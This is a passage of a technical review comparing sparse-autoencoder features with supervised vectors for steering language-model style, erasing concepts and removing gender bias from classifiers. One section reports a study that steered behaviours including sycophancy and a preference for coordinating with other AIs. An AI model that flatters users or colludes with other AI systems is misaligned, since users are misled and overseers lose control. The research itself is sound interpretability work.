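A developer who wants a model to write about one particular concept can't keep only the 50 best pairs. They need to know how likely the SAE is to have a feature that produces that concept. None of these studies reports that probability for concepts chosen independently of the SAE. AxBench's 0.165 comes closest, but its concepts come from descriptions of the SAE's own features.

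Good single features are scarce, so one option is to combine many. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, started from three fixed goals and labelled examples for each. They ranked SAE features by how differently they behaved on the two classes, then added up the top features' directions, weighted by their average strengths. The resulting vector resembles a difference in means with the less relevant features filtered out. They also tried replacing some of the chosen features with others that point in similar directions, because an SAE often splits one concept into several features and the ranking may find only some of them.

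They compared these vectors with a plain difference in means and a probe direction. The knowledge-conflict task tests how a model handles a prompt that contradicts what it has learned. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model and task | No steering | Difference in means | Probe direction | Best SAE combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
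| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 75.5 |

The last column shows the best of eight variants, picked after seeing the results, which biases its scores upward. But even the worst variant beat both supervised directions on three of the six tasks. This is better evidence for SAE steering than the AxBench replies, because the goals were fixed and both kinds of method had labels. However, the comparison doesn't include prompting or ReFT-r1, and its goals are broader than AxBench's topics.

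When the developer has already chosen the concept, a prompt is sensible to try first. If that fails and the developer has labels, the difference in means takes almost no compute and provides a baseline for any SAE feature or combination of features on the same validation prompts. Output scores and descriptions help shortlist features, but the developer still has to steer with each one at several strengths and read the replies.

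AxBench also measures only how well a method adds a concept to replies that would not otherwise contain it. Most developers with an unwanted behaviour want to remove it, and a feature that can make a model mention birdwatching in a biography of Walt Disney may not help stop the model from mentioning birdwatching when it otherwise would.

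## Controlling style in code and prose

The best-known case of SAE features outperforming supervised directions is *Sieve*, a case study published in December 2024 by Adam Karvonen and the research group Tilde Research. They stopped a model from using regular expressions in the software tests it wrote, and reported that SAE features did this better than prompts, contrastive (difference-in-means) steering vectors or linear probes.

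More studies have examined style in prose, but only one discussed here, on the style of literary translators, compares a supervised vector with SAE features on the same style. The others compare one of the two with prompting, or combine them on behaviours such as sycophancy.

### Tests without regular expressions

The problem came from Benchify, a company that uses language models to write fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs code on many generated inputs and checks that some property holds for all of them. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact pattern for matching text, and it's easy to get subtly wrong. Suppose a function removes the spaces from both ends of a username, and the test checks the result against `^\S.*\S$`, which requires the first and last characters not to be spaces. The pattern needs at least two characters, so the test fails on the username "a" even though the function is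 correct. A test that trims the result again and checks that nothing changes avoids this false alarm. Benchify had noticed that the model was much more likely to write tests without such false alarms when it used ordinary string methods instead of regexes, although these tests sometimes covered less.

Benchify had already told the model not to use regexes, but the prompt contained many other instructions. When the company changed the prompt to deal with regexes, the model started to ignore another instruction. Asking a second model to rewrite the answers hadn't solved the problem either. Dhruv Pai, a co-author of *Sieve*, said that repeating the ban just before the model began to write made no visible difference, though he called this very circumstantial evidence.

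Tilde Research trained top-k SAEs specially for this task, on layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Training took about nine hours of computing on A100 processors, which is very little for an SAE. The group doesn't recommend the SAEs for general use because the training text was so narrow, but the narrowness probably helped here, since an SAE trained only on code is more likely to learn a feature for regexes. Bricken and colleagues had likewise added biology text before testing their bioweapons classifier.

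Karvonen and colleagues tried constant edits and conditional ones, which shifted the activation along the chosen features' directions by an amount that depended on the features' strengths. The supervised baselines used probe directions, trained on datasets the team built, to detect regexes and steer away from them. The SAE features outperformed the baselines, and steering with them had fewer side effects.

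Benchify never deployed the result. Karvonen explained that the company was working on parts of its product unrelated to machine learning. The demonstration used a software library better suited to research than to large-scale use, so it didn't show how well the method would work in production.

### Why the probes lost

Sam Marks thought that, if the result held up, this was the first use of SAEs on a problem that somebody had actually run into. He said SAEs did better because it was difficult to build a dataset that isolated regex use, and because steering with the features had fewer off-target effects.

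A short program can find every regex in a piece of Python code, so a developer can label any number of examples automatically. But programs that use regexes also tend to process text, while programs without them may do anything. The difference in means between the two groups would therefore partly represent text processing in general, and subtracting it could make the model worse at using the string methods that Benchify wanted.

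The remedy is to have a language model write each test twice, once with a regex and once with string methods. Generating examples is inexpensive, as AxBench showed, but the two versions must differ as little as possible apart from the regex. Marks called the data problem "tricky and annoying" rather than structurally difficult, and he weakly guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAE features. He put the chance that the team had been unlucky with its dataset at about 30%.

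The smaller side effects surprised Marks more, because he had expected a written instruction to be more precise than a feature. One reply pointed out that a prompt is present on every input, while this kind of steering does nothing until the feature activates. The amount of damage it avoids therefore depends on how well the SAE's encoder works as a detector.

That is an argument for gating rather than for sparsity. The two-dimensional example in the first section showed that a probe paired with a difference in means can also make a gated edit. To separate the benefit of the gate from that of the direction, a developer would steer along the SAE feature's direction and along a difference in means, each with no gate, with the SAE feature as the gate, and with a probe as the gate. If the difference in means did as well as the feature once both had the same gate, the SAE's advantage would come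 from its gating. If the feature still did better, the advantage would come from its direction. The strength of all six versions needs to be chosen separately, because gating allows a stronger edit.

A gate that detects regexes accurately can still act too late. Karvonen noted that by the time a model writes a line with a regex, it has often already committed to one, for instance by not importing the modules that another solution would need. Labels for a probe should therefore also mark the tokens that lead up to a regex, and an SAE feature needs to be active on those tokens.

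Marks also suspected that the problem would disappear in larger models, because they are better at following long lists of instructions. Llama 3.1 8B is small and dates from 2024, so it makes sense to test the same prompt on a stronger model before training anything.

### Filtering the output

Since a program can recognise a regex, one can also discard any test that contains one and ask the model for another. Karvonen said in response to this suggestion that the team hadn't considered it, but that it was a strong baseline and he expected it to do well.

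The cost depends on how often the model fails. If it breaks $n$ rules independently, each with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts until one passes them all is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^n} .$$

One commenter in the discussion calculated that a model that breaks a single rule 10% of the time needs 1.11 attempts on average to produce a compliant output, and that reducing the failure rate to 1% barely lowers that number. With twenty such rules, the average falls from 8.2 attempts at a 10% failure rate to 1.2 at 1%. Filtering therefore suits a developer with one unwanted habit that is easy to recognise and not too common, since avoiding regexes would take ten attempts on average if nine in ten tests contained one.

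Resampling only the offending line would take less compute, but Karvonen thought whole blocks would be necessary, again because the model's approach is set early. Another researcher had proposed checking for regexes every 100 tokens and, when one appeared, going back 100 tokens and inserting a code comment that forbids regexes. Pai thought this was a reasonable baseline, but objected that resampling took a lot of compute and that the comment was hard to insert in a useful place. Storing the model's earlier computations would avoid most of the extra compute.

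Karvonen's response was to look for problems where string matching can't tell success from failure, because he expected steering to be most practical there. Most unwanted habits in prose are like this. For example, no simple pattern can detect a condescending tone or a stilted translation.

### A literary translator's style

In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried to make models imitate particular translators. They used novels in seven languages, each with two published English translations, and gave every method 20 example paragraphs by the target translator. They computed a difference in means between the translator's versions and the model's own, and trained ReFT, the kind of fine-tuning that includes AxBench's LoReFT, on the same examples. The prompts contained either all 20 examples or a style description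 that GPT-4o wrote from them.

The SAE method ranks features by their mutual information with the label and keeps 40 of them, some typical of the translator and some of the model. While the model translates, it sets a minimum for the translator's features and a maximum for the model's:

$$z_i \leftarrow \max(z_i, m_i^+), \qquad z_j \leftarrow \min(z_j, m_j^-),$$

where $m_i^+$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on the translator's examples and $m_j^-$ the average strength of feature $j$ on the model's own.

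To measure style, Scalena and colleagues trained a classifier for each combination of novel and model. Each classifier predicted whether a paragraph came from the first translator, the second or the model, and average accuracy was 86%. In the table, "style" is the probability that the classifier gave to the intended translator, and "quality" is the Comet score, an automatic comparison of the output with the human translation.

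| Method | Gemma 2 2B: style | Quality | Gemma 2 9B: style | Quality | Llama 3.1 8B: style | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Description of the style | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
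| ReFT | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| SAE features | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The SAE features did better than the difference in means on both Gemma models but worse on Llama. Only one SAE was available for Llama, at layer 19, which may be a poor layer for style. The SAE's quality scores are slightly better throughout.

The Gemma results are weaker evidence for sparse features than they look. Scalena and colleagues tested many strengths for the SAE method on Gemma 2 2B and settled on 5, but they took the strength for the difference in means, 2, from earlier research. A badly chosen strength could easily lower that method's score by a few points. The methods also differ in more than their directions. The minimum and maximum leave a feature alone if it is already where it should be, whereas the difference in means adds the same vector every time. As the algorithm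 is written, the strength also multiplies the whole decoded activation, including the parts unrelated to style.

The SAE features were better than the difference in means at making the Gemma models' text sound less like a machine, but the difference in means was more specific to the right translator. Adding the classifier's probabilities for the two translators gives a score for sounding human at all, which on Gemma 2 2B was 0.39 for the SAE features and 0.27 for the difference in means. Dividing the style scores in the table by these totals gives the share that went to the right translator. It was 69%, 72% and 53% for the SAE features on the three models and 81%, 75% and 65% for the difference in means. This specificity may not matter to a developer who only wants to remove a mechanical tone, but it would matter to one who has to match a house style.

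At strengths of up to 150, the classifier's score for sounding human approached 100% in some languages while the text became unreadable, so a style score is useful only alongside a check on quality.

Putting 20 examples in the prompt worked about as well as the SAE features, but it slowed Gemma 2 9B from about 25 tokens per second to 17. Steering with the difference in means was as fast as the SAE method, so the speed advantage comes from steering rather than sparsity. The SAE method kept improving with more examples, while longer prompts eventually exceeded the model's context or the available memory.

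Scalena and colleagues also used linear probes to test whether prompting and steering change a model in the same way. They trained the probes on activations from prompts with examples, to predict whether the resulting translation would sound human. On SAE-steered activations, the probes predicted a human-sounding translation with an average probability of about 0.94 when steering changed the classifier's label from machine to human, and about 0.1 when the label stayed machine. The probes' training data included no steered activations, so prompting and steering apparently have similar effects inside the model.

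### Tone and readability in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared supervised difference-in-means vectors with prompts on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They didn't test SAE features. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment or readability, and tried the vectors on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

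The table gives average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles. A higher sentiment score means a more positive summary, and a higher difficulty score means more complex language. Positive steering makes the text more focused on the topic, more positive, or simpler.

| Property | Steering −2 | Steering −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering +1 | Steering +2 |
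|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

For sentiment, steering at a strength of 1 had about as much effect as a prompt, and doubling the strength had far more effect than any of the prompts tested. For readability, the prompt was better than steering at making the text complex, and strong steering towards simple language gave a worse result than moderate steering. In larger models, prompts and steering vectors gave similar control.

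Prompts barely affected the quality of the summaries, but strong steering damaged it. The model first invented facts to fit the requested style, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths it repeated words associated with the steering direction. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than readability vectors, presumably because making a summary of a grim article cheerful requires changing its content, while simplifying the language only requires changing the words. A developer who edits tone should therefore count factual errors as well as rating the tone.

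Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance. With a suitable prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment in Gemma 3 12B about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. This is a strong reason not to treat steering as a replacement for prompting, although combining them also worsened the damage at high strengths.

### A gate without an SAE

Braun and colleagues also tested a gate on their supervised vectors, which makes this the clearest evidence on gating by itself. From the two class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and their difference $v$, they computed

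$$p = \frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2} .$$

$p$ is 0 at the average example without the property and 1 at the average example with it. They steered at each token only if $p$ was at most 1, so text that already had the style was left unedited. A developer who wants to remove a style would instead steer only where $p$ is high.

In Gemma 3 4B, the gate reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control, especially over readability. Most of the changes were small compared with their variation between summaries. Braun and colleagues made the comparison at a single strength, so they didn't test whether the gate preserves more control than a weaker ungated vector that does equal damage. The gate is only useful if it does, because lowering the strength of an ungated vector also reduces both damage and control.

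A gate is also less useful in their task than in Benchify's. A sentiment vector applies to nearly every sentence of a summary, so there is little text for a gate to leave unchanged. Regexes take up a small part of a program, so a gate that works can leave almost all of it unchanged. Gating should help most with unwanted habits that are rare and local, whether the detector is a probe or an SAE feature.

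### Requests such as "be professional"

Auto Steer is a Goodfire tool that steers SAE features from a short written request. It generates texts with and without the requested behaviour, finds features that distinguish them and optimises their steering strengths. A week-long personal project from January 2025 compared it with adding the request to the prompt. The project tested ten requests, including "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts each on an 8B and a 70B Llama model. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it met the request.

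Prompting met the requests at least as well as Auto Steer in most cases and didn't reduce coherence, while Auto Steer lowered it by about 0.6 points. Using both gave the strongest behaviour, with a gain of about 0.4 points, but coherence still fell. In one failure, the request was "be creative", and a story about a magical forest turned into a string of words like "ideas" and "creative". Arad and colleagues had seen a similar failure with their feature for "primary".

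Choosing features more carefully helped. On the larger model, a version that had another language model pick three of the ten most relevant features beat Auto Steer on both ratings.

The project did not compare SAE features with a supervised vector, although one could have been computed as a difference in means from the texts Auto Steer had already generated. Its results are therefore evidence only on whether SAE features beat a prompt. Its author described the scores as directional signals, and Goodfire has since updated its software.

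### Cleaning a supervised vector with an SAE

A developer with labels can combine a supervised vector with an SAE. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to filter the labelled examples before computing the vector. They encoded the examples, found the $k$ features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, set all other features to zero and decoded. They then added back the SAE's original reconstruction error and computed a difference in means or trained a probe on the result.

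For the difference in means, the effect is easy to write down. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference in feature $i$'s average strength between the classes and $K$ is the set of features they kept, the cleaned vector is

$$v' = v - \sum_{i\notin K} \Delta_i\, d_i .$$

The filter removes many small differences, most of which are probably chance variation in a limited set of examples, but it can't remove large accidental ones. If all the examples with regexes were about processing text, a feature for text processing would differ strongly between the classes and stay in the vector.

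Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for coordinating with other AIs, so their results concern attitudes more than style. They counted how many of 50 replies showed the behaviour with steering and subtracted the count without steering. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six behaviours.

| Features kept, of 131,072 | Difference in means | Linear probe |
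|---|---|---|
| No filter | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

The filter improved the difference in means by up to 3.7 points and made the probe worse at every setting. Zhao and colleagues describe the results more favourably because they compare each unfiltered vector with the best of the four settings for that behaviour. On that basis, the difference in means for AI coordination improves from 38% to 46%, and the probe improves on four of the six behaviours. But each reply counts for 2 points, so the best of four attempts will often beat a single attempt by luck. The best value of $k$ also varied between behaviours with no clear pattern. Even at the best setting, the probe for AI coordination fell from 24% to 12%.

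In a further experiment, adding the discarded features back in increasing amounts generally made steering worse, which supports the idea that these features contain noise. A developer who already has a difference in means and a suitable SAE can easily try the filter on validation prompts, but the average gain is too small to justify training an SAE for it.

### Damage that standard benchmarks miss

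Many steering studies check for side effects with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that this check can miss a complete loss of coherence. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with difference-in-means vectors for six personas, including humorous and passionate ones, and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the replies for coherence. For every persona except the one that invents facts, MMLU changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the replies incoherent. IFEval, a test of following instructions, declined only after coherence had collapsed, and perplexity didn't track the collapse reliably.

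A likely reason is that MMLU requires only short multiple-choice answers, while small errors in a long reply build on each other. Anyone who edits style should therefore have a person or a model read full replies.

Coherence fell later and less steeply when Izawa and colleagues subtracted a persona vector to suppress a trait than when they added it to amplify the trait. This suggests that tests such as AxBench, which only add concepts, may overstate the damage that removing a habit would do.

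Izawa and colleagues also found a way to make the edit more selective without an SAE. They looked for the parts of the model that produce the persona, rather than editing the residual stream, where everything is already added together. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads whose outputs add up, so the team scored each head by how much it contributed to the layer's persona vector. In each model, three heads in one layer stood out, and they were the same three for every persona. Steering only those heads produced the personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. The method needs the same contrasting prompts as an ordinary difference in means, which makes it a natural alternative to SAE features when a supervised vector changes too much of the model's other behaviour.

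## Removing gender from a classifier of professions

The supervised methods discussed so far work best with examples that differ in the target behaviour and little else, but developers sometimes have no such examples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in which the labels fit an unwanted concept exactly as well as the wanted one. They used SAE features to remove the unwanted concept without labels for it.

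### Labels that fit two concepts

The texts came from Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The team trained a linear classifier to tell nurses from professors using Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters.

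A simplified calculation shows why these labels can't determine what the classifier learns. Let $y$ be 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and let $g$ be 1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose profession moves the activation by $s_p$ in one direction, and gender moves it by $s_g$ in a perpendicular direction. A probe with weights $w_p$ and $w_g$ on these directions gives the score

$$w_p s_p\, y + w_g s_g\, g = (w_p s_p + w_g s_g)\, y ,$$

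because $g=y$ for everyone in the training set. The training loss depends only on the sum in brackets, so it is the same for a pure profession detector, a pure gender detector and any mixture of the two. The penalty on large weights then decides between them. It favours the smallest weights that reach a given sum, which are proportional to $s_p$ and $s_g$, so profession and gender contribute to the score in the ratio $s_p^2 : s_g^2$. If gender moves the activation twice as far as profession does, it supplies four-fifths of the score. The probe then calls every male nurse a professor. It still makes no mistakes on the training set, or on any validation set from the same source.

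The real classifier came fairly close to this. On the balanced test set, its output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Since the four groups are equal in size, it must have been right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 24.5% of the time for female professors and male nurses, compared with 50% for random guessing.

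### The SHIFT procedure

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT. It begins by finding the features that the classifier relies on. The team had SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if the feature's strength $z_i$ became zero. Testing thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so they used gradients:

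$$\Delta m_i \approx -\,z_i\cdot \text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

with the average taken over ten points between zero strength and the actual strength. They added up the effects over all tokens of a biography, averaged them over biographies and kept the features with the largest effects. That left 67.

The team then inspected each feature by hand, looking at the texts from a general collection on which it was strongest and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the original biographies of male professors and female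 nurses.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. An ideal classifier would score 50 on gender. The column for female professors and male nurses gives the average for those two groups, calculated from the profession and gender figures.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Female professors and male nurses | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
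| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 91.1 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.6 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck probe uses only an activation's similarity to each of a list of concept vectors. It is the only competing method in the table that, like SHIFT, used no balanced data. For the two rows with 55 neurons or features, the team used labels instead of human judgement, removing the neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. SHIFT did as well as this method did with features, and much better than it did with neurons. The worst-group figure of 62.9 can't be right if the groups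 are equal in size, because it would put another group above 100%, so the comparison relies on the two averages. The team had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because almost none of them made sense to a reader.

With further training, SHIFT matched the classifier trained on balanced data in average accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group. The ratio above may explain why further training on the same ambiguous biographies didn't make the classifier rely on gender again. If switching off features cuts $s_g$ from twice $s_p$ to half of it, gender accounts for only a fifth of the score after retraining, so the classifier learns mostly from profession.

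This is the clearest success for SAE features in the classification experiments covered so far, but it's a small one, involving two professions and a 70-million-parameter model. The researchers also designed the bias themselves, so they knew to look for gender when they read the features. Someone who didn't know might have been unsure about some of the 55 features.

SHIFT also can't remove what the SAEs don't capture, and their reconstructions missed 1 to 15% of the variance in activations. A later paper, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), redrew the classifier's circuit with a general SAE and with one fine-tuned for a narrower domain. Both versions still contained unexplained error terms that affected the output.

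A developer who suspects gender could take an easier approach, which Marks and colleagues didn't test, and have a language model rewrite each biography with the gender reversed and the profession unchanged. This would produce a balanced training set without collecting new biographies, but it doesn't help someone who has no idea what the unwanted concept is.

### SAEBench automates the test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for spurious correlation removal. They had to replace the human reader to do this. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the test, it trains a probe on the unwanted label, such as gender, and sets to zero the $k$ features that contribute most to that probe. It then measures how much of the lost accuracy the biased classifier recovers without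 retraining:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

The score therefore measures whether a few features isolate gender, given gender labels. It doesn't test whether a person could find those features without labels, which was the main attraction of SHIFT.

By this formula, the original SHIFT result without further training would score $26.6/31.1$, or about 0.86. A Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because SHIFT edited features throughout the model, while the benchmark edits a single layer and covers other pairs of concepts. Still, they suggest that a typical SAE at one layer doesn't represent an unwanted concept in just a few features.

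Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality, usually did best on this test. Most other designs got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when the test removed more features to compensate. The team suspects that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features. The largest available SAE may therefore not be the best one for removing a broad concept.

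The Matryoshka advantage didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because small models represent professions and demographics less robustly. But SHIFT succeeded in a model less than half that size, which counts somewhat against their explanation.

These rankings now look doubtful. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, tested its scores a year later and, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), advises researchers to stop using its spurious-correlation score. With 500 features removed, the score fell as SAEs received more training. On the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when the test removed ten features. When it removed 500, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

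One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, so a test that always removes ten also removes nine that may be useful. SHIFT avoids this because the reader decides how many features to remove. Chanin's criticism therefore weakens SAEBench's comparison of designs more than it weakens the original experiment. A companion score, which checks whether removing one profession's features harms only that profession's probe, did no better in the audit.

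### Erasing gender with labels

A developer who has gender labels can remove gender without an SAE. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as logistic loss.

The guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same in every class. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score for women is its score at the average activation for women, and likewise for men. If the average activations are equal, so are the average scores. Replacing every individual score with that common average can't increase a convex loss, so a constant does at least as well as the classifier. If the average activations differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to predict gender better than a constant does.

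Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, the general formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot v}\; v, \qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}v ,$$

where $v$ is the difference in means, $\mu$ the average of all activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The direction $w$ is the same as the Fisher discriminant's. LEACE thus reads the concept with a probe and writes along the difference in means, which is the edit that worked in the two-dimensional example in the first section. Projecting out the difference in means also equalises the averages, but changes the activations more. Projecting out the probe direction usually leaves the averages unequal, which is why methods built on it have to train and remove one probe after another.

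LEACE can't solve the problem that Marks and colleagues posed. In their training data, gender and profession have identical labels, so $v$ is the same vector for both. An edit that hides gender from every linear classifier on these biographies also hides profession. LEACE needs gender labels on texts where gender and profession vary separately.

If those texts also have profession labels, the developer can train on them, which gave 93.0% in the table. LEACE is more useful when the gender labels come from other texts, or when many classifiers will use the same activations. Marks and colleagues mention LEACE as a method that needs gender labels but didn't run it, so there is no direct comparison with SHIFT.

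The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, while the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which applies the edit at every layer in turn. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole, not within each profession. Suppose that along some direction, women score one unit higher than men among nurses and one unit lower among professors. In a balanced dataset, the overall averages for men and women are equal, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but anyone who knows the profession can still infer gender from the score. Even with equal averages, a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5, because the two groups' scores can be distributed differently.

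### Accurate probes that learned something else

Labels in ordinary datasets rarely coincide as perfectly as in the biographies, but they often overlap partly. The question marks that Google DeepMind's team found in its harmless prompts are one example. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how accurate a probe can be without being trained on its concept.

They trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they collected images that didn't contain it but that the probe wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe with these false alarms as its positive examples. The second probes still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

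This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't show what a probe has learned. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues go further and conclude that the ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations, partly because the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. That conclusion is less convincing, because the first probe chose the second probe's positive examples, so the second would partly copy the first whatever the first had learned. The probes also had only 50 examples of each class and no penalty on their weights, which encourages overfitting.

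Their observation that researchers rarely inspect supervised probes bears directly on SHIFT. Researchers usually inspect directions found by an unsupervised method because they don't know what those directions mean, whereas a probe's label seems to explain it. A developer can inspect a probe too, by reading its top-scoring texts, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, or by using an SAE to break its direction into features.

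### Removing bias from image representations

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared 16 ways of finding a direction to remove in image models. For each method, they projected the direction out of the image's final representation and classified the image from what remained. "Collateral damage" is the accuracy lost on images without the concept.

The CelebA dataset contains photographs of faces with attributes such as smiling or baldness, and the classifier predicts whether the person is male. The ISIC dataset contains images of skin lesions. Neither dataset has pairs of images that differ only in the concept, so the benchmark can't use them to check whether the removal worked. For that check, the team used images with a misleading word printed across them, such as "husky" on a cat. The last two columns give the share of the accuracy lost to the word that the edit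 did not restore, so 0 means it restored all of it.

| Direction removed | CelebA: detection AUROC | CelebA: damage, points | ISIC: damage, points | "Husky" on cats: loss remaining | "Church" on goldfish: loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine, a type of probe | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 9.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
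| Difference in means, calculated on SAE features | 0.83 | 16.2 | 9.52 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Probe on 16 selected SAE features | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE features weighted by individual AUROC | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The first three columns are for the image model DINOv2, and the last two are for another image model, SigLIP. Probes detected concepts best and did little damage, but they left much of the watermark's effect in place. The difference in means removed more of the effect but did far more damage on faces. Both results fit the earlier two-dimensional example. A difference in means for baldness also contains maleness, since most bald people in such photographs are presumably men, so removing it damages a classifier of gender. This is a milder form of the earlier problem with professors and nurses.

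Zaigrajew and colleagues emphasise that the linear support vector machine often did more damage than SAE methods. On ISIC, however, the differences between the low-damage methods are well within their error bars. A method can also do little damage because it removes nothing important. The last method in the table did almost no damage on CelebA, but its directions for at least some quite different attributes were nearly the same (the average highest cosine was 1.00), so it can't have been isolating each attribute.

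The SAE methods that did little damage also selected or weighted features using labels, and simply calculating the difference in means on SAE features didn't help. The comparison omits LEACE, the obvious candidate for combining a probe's precision with the stronger removal achieved by a difference in means.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. Like Barez and colleagues, they hold that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Detection and steering act on a concept the developer supplies, whereas in a task such as finding out what makes people click on headlines, the researcher is looking for the concept. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer, even if the concept itself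 is familiar, such as surprise.

They apply this to the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues on detection and of Wu and colleagues on steering. They list spurious correlations in predictive models among the things SAEs could discover, and they acknowledge that results on known concepts have been improving.

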